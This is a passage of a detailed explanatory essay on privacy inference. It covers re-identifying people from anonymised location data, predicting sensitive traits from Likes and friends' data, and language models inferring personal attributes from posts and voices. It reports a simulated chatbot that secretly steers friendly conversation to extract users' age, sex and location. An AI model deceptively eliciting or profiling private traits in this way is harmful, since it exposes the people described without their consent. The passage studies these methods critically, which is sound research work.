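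The next step is to label home and work. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2026) defines home as the place where a person appears most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and work as the place where they appear most often between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. By this rule, stop A is the home and stop B is the workplace. The rule would mislabel a night nurse's hospital as home and their home as work.

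The attacker then looks up the remaining stops in a public directory of places, and may conclude that the phone belongs to a teacher with kidney disease who goes to church and supports the party. Any of this could be wrong, because the person might clean the school, see the dentist, repair the party's computers or sing in a choir that rents the church. More weeks of data would help settle some of these doubts. If the phone went to stop C three times a week for a month, dialysis would be a much better explanation than dental treatment.

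Software can label places automatically, but it is most accurate for the least sensitive ones. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called Placer that sorted places into 14 categories, including places of worship, and was right 73% of the time. Most of that accuracy came from homes and workplaces, where people spend most of their time.

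Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a map of places. Primault and colleagues also describe an analyst who compared taxi drivers' breaks with the five daily Muslim prayer times to find drivers who might be Muslim. Other researchers looked for places where San Francisco taxi drivers had switched off their GPS for hours, and found a plausible home for 20 of 90 drivers. Satellite photographs of some of these homes showed a yellow cab parked outside.

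The last step is to predict where the person will go next. A simple way to do this is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next stop depends only on the present one:

Pr(next stop is j, if now at i) = trips from i to j / all trips from i.

The phone left home six times during the week: four times for the school, once for the clinic building and once for the church. The chain so far gives the school a probability of 4/6, or 67%, as the next stop after home. Counting only weekdays raises it to 4/5. From the school, the phone went straight home four times out of five and to the party office once. A longer trace would let the attacker calculate separate probabilities for Tuesdays. Other people's traces can also help. According to *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, even the traces of strangers who visit the same places at similar times contain much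 of the information needed to predict a person's movements.

### Finding Nagoya in an anonymous grid

In 2024 researchers released YJMob100K, a dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. To hide where and when the data came from, they gave each location as a square in a 200-by-200 grid and numbered the days from 0 to 74. Mishra and colleagues worked out both the real places and the real dates.

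Mishra and colleagues first counted the points in each grid square to map how busy each part of the area was. They compared this map with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. The publishers might have rotated or mirrored the grid, so they tried all eight orientations. For each one, they divided the grid into 25 blocks and calculated a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the blocks have the same order from emptiest to fullest on both maps. The correlation for Nagoya was close to 1 after they flipped the grid and turned it by 90 degrees. Pintér had already used density to find the area in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (2024). Mishra and colleagues went further by moving the grid over the map of Nagoya in small steps until the match stopped improving.

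The reported metre-level accuracy applies to the position of the grid. The squares are about 500 metres wide, so a record places someone in a neighbourhood but not in a particular building.

To find the dates, they counted the active users in each half-hour of each day and had an algorithm sort the days into two types. One type had sharp peaks in the morning and evening, when people commute, while in the other activity rose more slowly and declined more gently. The types mostly alternated in runs of five and two days, as working weeks and weekends do, so Day 0 had to be a Sunday.

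Five weekdays looked like days off: Days 1, 8, 29 and 50, all Mondays, and Day 37, a Tuesday. The researchers searched Japan's holiday calendars from 2015 to 2024 for the same pattern and found only one starting date (Day 0) that fitted, 15 September 2019. Day 37 was then 22 October, a national holiday for the new emperor's enthronement ceremony. Two further checks supported the date. Activity in residential areas was lowest on Day 27 (12 October), when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. The square containing a large exhibition centre was unusually busy during six events held there that autumn, most of all during the Nagoya Motor Show.

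With the real places and times restored, one known point was enough to single out about 13% of people, and two were enough for about 97%. Restoring them lets an attacker who knows that a colleague was at the motor show on a certain afternoon look for that colleague in the data. It didn't make anyone more unique, because people who share a numbered square also share the real neighbourhood.

About 68% of people had a combination of home and work squares that nobody else in the dataset had. Adding another frequently visited place raised this to 91%. About 2,000 people had been in a square that no one else in the dataset visited.

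The results on sensitive visits are harder to interpret. More than half of the people who had been in sensitive squares could be singled out by the three such squares they visited most. Mishra and colleagues counted a square as sensitive if it contained a place whose name matched a list of keywords, which included "pharmacy", "temple" and "shrine" as well as "addiction". A Japanese city has many shrines and pharmacies, so being in such a square reveals little about why someone was there. The researchers did not try to name anyone, and they reported the problem to the dataset's publishers and to Japan's privacy regulator.

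### What noise did to the Nagoya data

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether other protections would have worked better. The first was geo-indistinguishability, which moves each point by a random distance in a random direction. Any two places a distance r apart must be almost equally likely to produce the same reported place y:

Pr(y | place 1) / Pr(y | place 2) ≤ e^(εr).

Here ε sets the strength of the protection and is unrelated to unicity. A smaller ε means more noise. With noise set for a radius of 1 kilometre, Nagoya was still clearly the best match. Errors in locating people's homes grew only to a limited extent as the researchers added noise.

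The reason is that repeated reports can be averaged. Suppose the noise moves each point by 1 kilometre on average. It would be hard to tell from one night's report which street a person lives in. But the errors point in random directions and largely cancel out, so the average of 75 nightly reports would typically be about 125 metres from the true home.

The second method, generalised randomised response, either keeps the true square or replaces it with a random one. With k squares, it keeps the true one with probability

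e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

Attackers found far fewer homes and workplaces when ε was 2 or below, but estimates of population distribution were badly distorted. When ε was 6 or above, those estimates were good, but attackers did almost as well as with the original data.

An attacker can succeed at ε = 6 even though, on a grid of 40,000 squares, the formula keeps only about 1% of the true locations. If someone has 300 night-time records, all from home, about three of them would still show the home square. The other 297 would be scattered so widely that three would rarely fall on the same square, so the home square would usually still be the most common. At ε = 2 the method keeps only about one true location in 5,400, which hides the home but also removes nearly all the other information in the data.

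The third method scrambled the squares separately for each person. This made the data almost useless for studying a city, but Nagoya still ranked as the most likely city.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot protect large movement datasets without ruining them. Their tests support this conclusion for methods that alter each point separately. They did not test artificial traces or methods that protect a whole trace at once, some of which they considered too slow for a dataset this large.

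### Attacks on real traces

Attempts to put names to traces, or to match traces from two sources, have been much less successful than unicity figures would suggest. For *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) collected at least two weeks of GPS tracks from each of 172 drivers. Krumm used four algorithms to estimate where each driver lived, then looked up the coordinates in an online directory of names and addresses. The best algorithm led to the correct name for 9 of the 172 drivers, or about 5%. Krumm found a larger share of home addresses than of names. An attack like this works only if the driver parks near home, the coordinates lead to the right building, and the directory lists the driver as living there.

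Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test with the Shanghai phone records. They assumed the attacker knew the locations that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo during the same week. The phone company knew which accounts belonged to which phones, so the researchers could check every match without seeing names. Five points from a phone trace singled out more than 75% of people in the phone data. But the best of seven existing matching algorithms scored only about 20%, even for people with many Weibo records. One of the two best was an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix algorithm.

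The 20% is not a share of correct matches. Each algorithm ranked the phone traces by how well they fitted a Weibo user, and earned

(k − (x − 1)) / k

if the right trace came in place x among the top k, and nothing if it came lower. With k = 10, third place would earn 0.8. The share of people whose true trace came first can therefore be no higher than 20%, and was probably lower. The test also made the task easier than it would usually be, because everyone in the Weibo data was certain to be in the phone data.

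Most of the gap comes from how researchers measure unicity. As in the Netflix tests, they take the known points from the trace they are trying to find, so the points always match. Pyrgelis and colleagues did this too, partly because identifying the people who wrote real posts would have been unethical. Points from another device or service may give a different place or time. In Shanghai, more than 37% of Weibo locations were over 2 kilometres from where the phone network placed the same person in the same hour. Only 30% of Weibo records fell in the same hour as the matching network record. If an attacker required four records to match to the hour, and each had an independent 30% chance, the right trace would pass less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%).

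Some of these mismatches come from weak GPS signals indoors and from apps that save battery by reusing an old position. Other mismatches come from the users themselves. Wang and colleagues cite research in which about 40% of check-ins on Foursquare, an app for announcing where you are, were more than 500 metres from the user's real position. Some users check in to places they haven't visited to win virtual badges.

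The other problem was too little data. The average Weibo user left about four records in the week, from fewer than two different places. Unicity measured with five points is of little use to an attacker who has only two points.

Wang and colleagues then wrote algorithms that allow for errors in both place and time and fill in missing hours from people's usual movements. The best one scored 41% for people with more than ten records and over 77% for people with about ten different places. Few Weibo users had that many places, but the result suggests that the high unicity figures are a better guide to what an attacker could do with plenty of data than with sparse data.

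### Following one phone

An attacker who wants to find one person and can check the answer doesn't need an algorithm that works on millions of people. Primault and colleagues describe an analyst who used published records of New York taxi trips to find where frequent visitors to a nightclub went home. The analyst could identify some of them with high probability by looking up the addresses on Google and Facebook. Celebrities were even easier to follow, because press photographs of them getting into taxis often showed the cab's number.

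Location data from apps can be more precise than either the Nagoya or the Shanghai records, and companies trade it. In 2018 reporters at The New York Times examined a database held by one such company. One phone left a house in upstate New York at about seven each school day and went to a middle school 14 miles away. Only one person, a maths teacher, made that journey. She later let the reporters go through her data, which included a visit to a dermatologist and a weight-loss meeting. The reporters had needed only her home and workplace to identify her, a pair that was unique for 68% of people in Nagoya.

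In November 2025, the German news site netzpolitik.org, Le Monde and other European newsrooms reported that they had identified people working for the European Union, some of them in senior posts, from phone location data. The journalists got the data from free samples that brokers hand out to attract customers.

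## How are private traits predicted from ordinary behaviour and writing?

Some behaviour has an obvious link to a private trait, such as a visit to a kidney clinic recorded by a phone. Most behaviour doesn't, but a computer can find faint links by comparing thousands of people whose traits are known. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* notes that personality researchers call the traces people's behaviour leaves "behavioural residue". Browsing histories and turns of phrase are examples. Using these traces to predict a trait is a form of attribute inference.

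### From Likes to traits

The best-known study of this kind, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), analysed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Likes are clicks of approval for things such as bands, films, brands and slogans. The volunteers had used a Facebook application that offered psychological tests and had shared their profiles with the researchers.

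The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not, and about 99.7% of the cells were 0. A formula with a separate weight for every Like would have had nearly as many weights as there were people, and would mostly have fitted coincidences. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds sets of Likes that tend to occur together, to replace the 55,814 columns with 100 new ones, called components, that summarised each person's tastes.

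The last step was a separate regression for each trait. For a number such as age, it has the form

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀,

where the Cs are the person's components and the computer chooses α and the βs to fit people whose age is known. For a yes-or-no trait, the same kind of sum gives the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person has the trait. Suppose the sum is −3.2 for someone with average tastes, which means a probability of about 4%. If another person's Likes add 2 to the sum, the odds rise more than sevenfold, but the probability is still only 23%.

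Kosinski and colleagues fitted each formula on nine-tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. They reported results for yes-or-no traits as AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Groups to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white people | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
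| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 |
| People whose parents separated before they were 21, and others | 0.60 |

Smoking, drinking, drug use and relationship status came out between 0.65 and 0.73.

Few of these predictions relied on Likes that directly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an openly gay page, so the model had to use popular pages such as Britney Spears, which were only moderately informative. Some links had no obvious explanation. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

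To see how much data the method needs, the researchers took 500 people with at least 300 Likes each and made predictions from random subsets of their Likes. Predictions from even one Like were better than chance. Each further Like helped less than the one before, probably because liking a tenth country singer adds little information beyond the first nine. The typical volunteer had 68 Likes.

### What an AUC of 0.88 means

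An AUC of 0.88 means that, if one gay man and one straight man are picked at random, the model has an 88% chance of giving the gay man the higher score. Kosinski and colleagues describe this as telling the two groups apart correctly in 88% of cases, which is easily misread. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for instance, reports that Likes can predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. In practice, someone using such a model has a single man's score, not a pair of men of whom exactly one is known to be gay, and must decide whether that score is high enough to flag him.

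If the scores of people with and without the trait follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off with about 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. As an example, this test could be applied to 1,000 people, 4% of whom have the trait, which is close to the 4.3% of men whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled gay.

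| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Don't have it | 192 | 768 | 960 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 224 flagged people have the trait, so a flag is right about one time in seven. The test wrongly flags only a fifth of the people without the trait, but there are 24 times as many of them as people with it.

The same test would be right four times in five if half the population had the trait. So a model can predict sex fairly reliably and a rare illness unreliably, even with the same AUC for both.

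An attacker can also raise the cut-off. With the same bell curves, a cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% of people without the trait would flag about 20 people, half of whom would have it, but it would miss 30 of the 40 people with the trait. The AUC is a poor guide to how well a model does at such strict cut-offs. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether two podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. Two models had nearly the same AUC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate one found more than twice as many of the same-speaker pairs as the other.

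Whether one in seven is good enough depends on the use. It is more than three times the base rate of 4%, which may be enough for an advertiser. Kosinski and colleagues mention a large American retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records to time its offers. A wasted voucher costs the shop little, but the researchers point out that vouchers for maternity clothes could put an unmarried woman in danger from her family, whether or not she is pregnant.

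### What later studies found

For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

Later work has broadly confirmed these modest figures for personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and the other found an average of about 0.3. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) applied the method to income in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. They predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from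 their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Likes and updates added information beyond people's demographic details.

Researchers disagree about how much such correlations reveal about one person. *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people, and considers the personality predictions less successful for individuals. If scores follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would correctly identify the more extraverted of two random people about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kosinski and colleagues reply, in effect, that questionnaires are imperfect too. When people took the openness test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50, not far above the 0.43 for predictions from Likes. That is a fair point about openness, but for most other traits the predictions from Likes did only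 about half as well as a repeated test.

The people in the study also differ from the people with most to lose. The researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of each profile, so the model learned from men who had stated their preference on Facebook. Men who hide their preference may also avoid the Likes that would suggest it, and the study can't show how well the model would work on them.

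### How a language model guesses without being trained for the task

Kosinski's method needs data on thousands of people whose traits are known, and a new formula for each trait. A large language model such as GPT-4 needs neither, because it learned which expressions, prices, routines and places go with which kinds of people while being trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. An attacker can paste in someone's comments and ask for the author's age, income or where the author lives.

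*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how private traits can be predicted from writing, using comments modelled on real ones from the discussion site Reddit but invented to protect people's privacy.

| What the author mentions | What the model needs to know | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work | Drivers make this turn mainly in Melbourne | Lives in Melbourne |
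| Watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade | American children start first grade at about six | Born around 1963 |
| A discount ticket for one zone, and Stanley Park | Both belong to Vancouver | Lives in Vancouver |
| Compulsory "RS" after leaving school in Switzerland | RS is army training, compulsory only for men | Male |

One comment is often not enough, and then the model has to combine weak clues. Probability theory gives a way to see how much they can add. Suppose 10% of the users of a forum are students, so the odds that a given user is one are 1 to 9. The user mentions rent worries, evening shifts, cheap recipes and a deadline in May, each of which is twice as common among students. If the clues are independent, each doubles the odds:

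1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/9,

or a probability of 64%. None of the four comments would have raised it above 18% alone. If rent worries and cheap recipes are really the same clue, because both come from having little money, the probability is only 47%. A language model doesn't necessarily do this sum, and may well count the same clue twice.

Staab and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had learned the statistical patterns needed for such guesses by giving it a few facts about people from US census data, such as area, occupation and marital status. Without being shown any examples, it predicted income, sex and place of birth almost as well as conventional models trained on about 100,000 records. It also correctly predicted the sex of 90.2% of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition scored 82.2%, though on a different sample of users.

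### The Reddit test

The main experiment used 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and 2016. Staab and colleagues read the comments and labelled what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, home and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from and look things up online, while the nine language models they tested got only the comments and their dates. The researchers then counted how often each model's answers matched their labels, leaving out labels they were unsure of.

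GPT-4 did best: its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), and least accurate on education (68%) and income (63%). It correctly identified where the person lived 86% of the time. After a commercial tool had removed every place name and organisation it could detect, GPT-4 was still right about where the person lived 55% of the time, which means that much of the information must have been in indirect clues.

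Two people took a week, or 112 hours in all, to label the profiles, which comes to roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, so it is often described as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed figure is generous because eight copies of the program ran at once. A single copy would have taken nearly four hours, which is still about 30 times faster. The cost matters more, since it decides whether someone can afford to profile a whole forum instead of one person.

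Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while secretly steering it towards the user's age, sex and where they live. The chatbot inferred 59% of these facts correctly. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the test did not measure how real people would react to the questions.

### Tracing a guess to particular posts

By 2026 researchers were also asking which posts make a guess possible. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a person's posts one at a time and extracts items such as "part-time job" or "saving on groceries". It stores these in a network that records how they are related and which post each came from. To guess the person's income, the system retrieves the parts of the network related to money and work, and a language model makes the guess, citing the records it used. The system can then look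 up the posts those records came from.

On SynthPAI, a set of invented Reddit users, GraphProfiler got 86.7% of attributes right. Simpler methods did slightly better. Staab's method, which gives the model all the comments at once, scored 88.7%, and AutoProfiler, a system of cooperating AI agents, scored 88.3%. Khan and colleagues accepted slightly lower accuracy so that they could trace the guesses. All three methods ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these figures don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Accuracy depends heavily on the model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tests ways to rewrite text to reveal less, reports an accuracy of only about 50% on open models before any rewriting.

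The more persuasive test used 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments, an average of 450 each. The researchers checked predictions against the age and sex that users had stated in tags beside their usernames, and removed comments that directly revealed either. GraphProfiler was right about age for 81% of users and about sex for 88.5%, or 84.6% overall. Staab's approach scored 92.1%, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model.

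GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a user's posts for each guess. Khan and colleagues tested whether those posts mattered, using 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly. When they deleted the cited posts and ran the system again, accuracy fell from 100% to 73%. Deleting the same number of random posts lowered it to 88%, so only about 15 points of the 27-point drop came from deleting the cited posts in particular. The system would therefore still guess correctly most of the time if someone deleted every cited post, because other posts contain clues to the same attributes.

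### What a voice gives away

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 audio-capable language models on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. They told the models to ignore the words and judge only the voice. They took most of the labels for the speakers' traits from official biographies and other public records.

| Trait | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
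|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% |
| Health | 43% | 50% |
| Age group | 31% | 50% |
| Social stratum | 27% | 47% |
| Income | 26% | 61% |
| Accent | 26% | 54% |
| Weight | 25% | 44% |
| Education | 15% | 58% |

Gender is easy to hear, and the open models almost never refused to name it. The averages for the other attributes are low, partly because some models refused to answer, which counts as a wrong answer. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight, so it scored zero on that attribute.

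The high scores on income should be read with caution. Wang and colleagues also gave the models empty recordings to see how they would answer without evidence. Some of the weaker models gave nearly the same spread of answers whether or not there was a voice. One of them, MERaLiON, had the second-best score on income, at 52%. It may have had a default answer that happened to suit a set of lecturers. For health, the researchers used a different kind of sound, taking the clips from a collection of coughs, sighs, laughs and throat-clearing.

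Wang and colleagues conclude that the information is in the voice, because models given only a transcript did much worse. But those models scored below random guessing, and a lack of information would only reduce their scores to chance. Refusals may explain the remaining shortfall, in which case the comparison can't show how much the words contributed.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues examined the words separately, using transcripts from more than 12,500 podcast speakers. They gave models about 200 words from one speaker and a longer sample from another, and asked whether the two were of the same sex. The best model was wrong 38% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The transcripts also gave a weak signal of accent and almost none of age. However, the researchers had only another program's estimates of age from the recordings, and people who listened to a sample agreed with the estimated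 age group just 64% of the time.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Guessing sex from text thus looks almost perfect on Reddit and poor on podcasts. Some of the difference comes from the podcast task, which requires a correct judgement about two people. If a model is right about each speaker with probability q, and its errors are independent, it compares them correctly with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

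Being right 62% of the time then corresponds to a q of about 75%, which is still far below the 98% in the Reddit test.

The rest probably has much to do with which people and facts each test included. Staab and colleagues drew their comments from 381 forums, chosen because people there were likely to reveal something. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and the researchers were confident enough to label 1,066 of them, about a quarter. GPT-4 scored 85.5% on that quarter. For the other facts, an experienced reader had found too little evidence to label them confidently. Tsaprazlis and colleagues, by contrast, kept speakers whether or not they said anything revealing.

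SynthPAI has a stricter filter. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 300 people and write their comments, then tagged what a reader could infer. They kept a tag only if it matched the invented profile, which left 1,110 of 2,400 facts. Khan and colleagues used 700 of them. All the comments stayed in the dataset, but the test leaves out the facts that human readers guessed wrongly, which a profiler would probably be more likely to get wrong too. Khan and colleagues also accepted the right country when the label was a city. This may partly explain why their scores are higher than the 76% GPT-4 reached in 2024.

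Human labels are also weak evidence of the truth. Staab and colleagues did not ask the Reddit users about themselves, so a model that made the same mistakes as the researchers would have scored as correct. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same profiles and agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were on attributes that people also disagreed about.

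Invented authors solve that problem because their creators know the right answers, but they may be easier to profile than real people. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, the writing styles and the comments, under instructions to reflect each profile strongly without stating the facts outright. A model from the same family may have learned the same stereotypes, such as how a divorced nurse writes, which would make the profiles easier for it to infer. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that 40 people asked to tell the comments from real ones were right only 51.9% of the time, and that 18 language models produced the same pattern of results as on real profiles, with scores about 10% lower. This is good evidence that SynthPAI can be used to compare models, but weaker evidence that it can be used to estimate how exposed a real person is, since a single comment can look genuine while the whole history is unusually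 consistent. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced AutoProfiler, adds that the invented users write fewer and much shorter posts than real ones, which makes them harder to profile, so the biases don't all run in the same direction.

The eight attributes in these text benchmarks don't include diagnoses, religion or sexual orientation. Everyone has some value for each attribute, and most of the attributes have a few common values. If only one person in 25 has a trait, even a model with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right about only one in seven of the people it flagged. The published accuracies don't show how often a model would wrongly attribute such a trait to someone.

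Tests on products that build profiles of their users suggest that wrong attributions are common. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) found that language models assign users attributes that the evidence doesn't support at rates between 27% and 59%, depending on the task. Asking a model to rate its own claims helps somewhat, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.83 for separating unsupported claims from supported ones. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical mistake with shopping data, in which a model treats a single gift, or toys bought in bulk for resale, as a sign of the buyer's own lasting tastes. Real conversations are also harder than synthetic ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), which used 550 conversations from 50 users, people judged an additional 22% of the extracted attributes problematic when the conversations were real.

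The person described is often the only one who can tell whether a guess is right. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chats. For example, a model might infer from a request for help with a sick note that the writer feels under pressure at work. The users were more often curious than upset, but most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Sometimes this was because it was accurate and they wanted it hidden, and sometimes because it gave a wrong or distorted picture of them.

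## How do other people's records reveal relationships and facts about those who shared nothing?

These predictions all started from something the person had said or done. But someone who posts nothing may have friends who post a lot. People tend to resemble those they are tied to, which sociologists call homophily. An attacker who knows who a person's friends are can therefore guess the person's traits from theirs, without knowing whether they became friends because they were alike or grew alike later.

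Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree tried this with sexual orientation in 2007, as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and published the results in 2009 as *Gaydar*. According to FlowingData, they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and found that gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men. They then used logistic regression, as Kosinski and colleagues later did with Likes, to predict a man's orientation from the share of his friends who identified as gay men.

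Such evidence can build up quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 4% of men are gay and that everyone has 100 friends, including an average of 0.7 gay men if the user is a straight man and 4.9 if he is gay. If friends are independent of one another, each additional gay man among them multiplies the odds that the user is gay by seven.

| Gay men among the user's 100 friends | Probability that he is gay |
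|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 91% |

People often make friends in groups. A straight man who joins a choir with several gay members may befriend all of them, so the true probabilities would rise more slowly.

The evidence that the students' program worked is thin. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* quotes a newspaper report that the students couldn't check all their predictions, but that the program seemed quite accurate for men, judging by what the students knew about them from outside Facebook. It worked less well for lesbians and bisexual people, according to The Escapist.

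### People without an account

When a user lets an app read the phone's address book, the company behind the app also gets the details of people who never signed up. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) uses the term "full shadow profiles" for what a social network could infer about such people, and tests the idea on a network's existing users. The researchers treated some users as members and the rest as people who had never joined. They discarded the age, sex and relationship status of these "non-users" and kept only their links to members who had shared their contact lists. A program then used those links to predict the non-users' sexual orientation.

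How much a company can see of a non-user's relationships depends on how many people have accounts and how many of them share their contacts, neither of which the non-user controls. If half of a non-user's 50 acquaintances have accounts, and 40% of those share their contact lists, the company sees ten of the 50 relationships.

People who do have an account but publish only their list of contacts face a similar risk. *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* (Gayo-Avello, 2010) tested a method that starts from a small number of users whose traits are known and infers other users' traits from their contacts. Gayo-Avello concluded that publishing one's contacts is enough to risk exposing sensitive traits.

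### How much ten friends can reveal

Take a trait measured on a scale, such as how religious someone is. Suppose that a person and n friends all correlate with one another at r, and that each person's trait has a variance of 1. The best prediction uses the friends' average. Its covariance with the person's trait is r, and its variance is (1 + (n − 1)·r) / n. The share of the variation in the person's trait that the friends explain is the square of the covariance divided by the variance:

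n·r² / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

| Friends whose trait is known | Explained if r = 0.5 | Explained if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 45% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 20% |

The gains shrink because the friends also resemble one another, so each new friend's data adds little to what the others' data already revealed. In this model, a trait has one part that the whole circle shares and another that is unique to each person. Averaging over more friends improves the estimate of the shared part, which accounts for a fraction r of the variation, but reveals nothing about the personal part.

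A person can't remove the shared part by withholding their own data, because the formula uses only their friends' data. The attacker can estimate r from other people who have disclosed the trait. Even if five of the ten friends also withhold their data, the explained share at r = 0.5 falls only from 45% to 42%, so one person's refusal of consent has a limited effect.

Friends from separate circles would reveal more. If ten friends each correlate with the person at 0.5 but with one another at only 0.3, together they explain 68% of the variation.

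### Predicting a person's words from their contacts' words

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, looked for a similar limit on how well people's writing can be predicted. They studied 927 Twitter users who wrote in English and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated how often an ideal program could predict a user's next word from those accounts' earlier posts.

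Their method looks for repeated phrases. At each word in the user's posts, it finds the shortest run of words starting there that the contact had not already written. Longer runs mean that the contact's posts contain more of what the user goes on to write. The uncertainty that remains about each word is

bits per word = log₂(number of words the contact has written) / average length of the runs.

If a contact has written 65,536 words and the runs average two words, the uncertainty is 16 / 2 = 8 bits. That is equivalent to choosing among 256 words, compared with about 5,000 in a typical user's vocabulary. Another formula converts the bits into the highest possible share of correct predictions.

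| Posts used for the prediction | Highest possible share of next words predicted |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 53% |
| The user's contacts' | 60.8% |
| The user's own and the contacts' | 64.0% |
| Strangers' | 51.2% |

The last three figures are extrapolations to an unlimited number of accounts. Eight or nine contacts were enough to match the user's own posts. Since 60.8 is 95% of 64.0, Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy about a user who left.

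Much of that 95% comes from patterns common to ordinary English, since strangers' posts alone give 51.2%. Contacts' posts improve on this by 9.6 points, and adding the user's own posts raises the improvement to 12.8 points. By this measure, contacts supply 75% of what a platform could learn about the particular user.

These are upper limits, and no program in the study made the predictions. Predicting someone's next word is also different from predicting their health or religion. The result is even weaker evidence about people who never joined, because the researchers identified each user's contacts from that user's own posts. Some of the contacts' posts were presumably also replies to the user. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that contacts may behave differently after someone leaves.

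Contacts who often mentioned the user gave more information. Those who posted eight times a day gave 23% less than those who posted once a day, perhaps because they covered many topics that had little to do with the user.

### Inferring a tie from shared places

An attacker without a list of a person's friends can try to infer one. In *Inferring Social Ties from Geographic Coincidences* (2010), Crandall, Backstrom and colleagues used the times and places of some 38 million photographs that about half a million people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Two people taking photographs in about the same place at about the same time, on as few as three occasions and in different places, could be enough to predict with high probability that they were socially connected, according to the university's summary, which Marot reposted on a photography forum.

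Three coincidences can be enough to infer a friendship because each one multiplies the odds. Suppose one pair of users in 10,000 are friends, and friends are 30 times as likely as strangers to take photographs in the same place on the same day. One coincidence raises the probability of friendship to only 0.3%, two raise it to 8%, and three to 73%. The calculation fails if the coincidences have a common cause. Two strangers who work in the same building will be in the same place every weekday, so coincidences in unrelated places are much better evidence.

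### Finding a partner in a list of friends

Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, asked whether the shape of a network also reveals what kind of tie two people have. For about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner, they tried to identify the partner using only the user's friends and the links among those friends.

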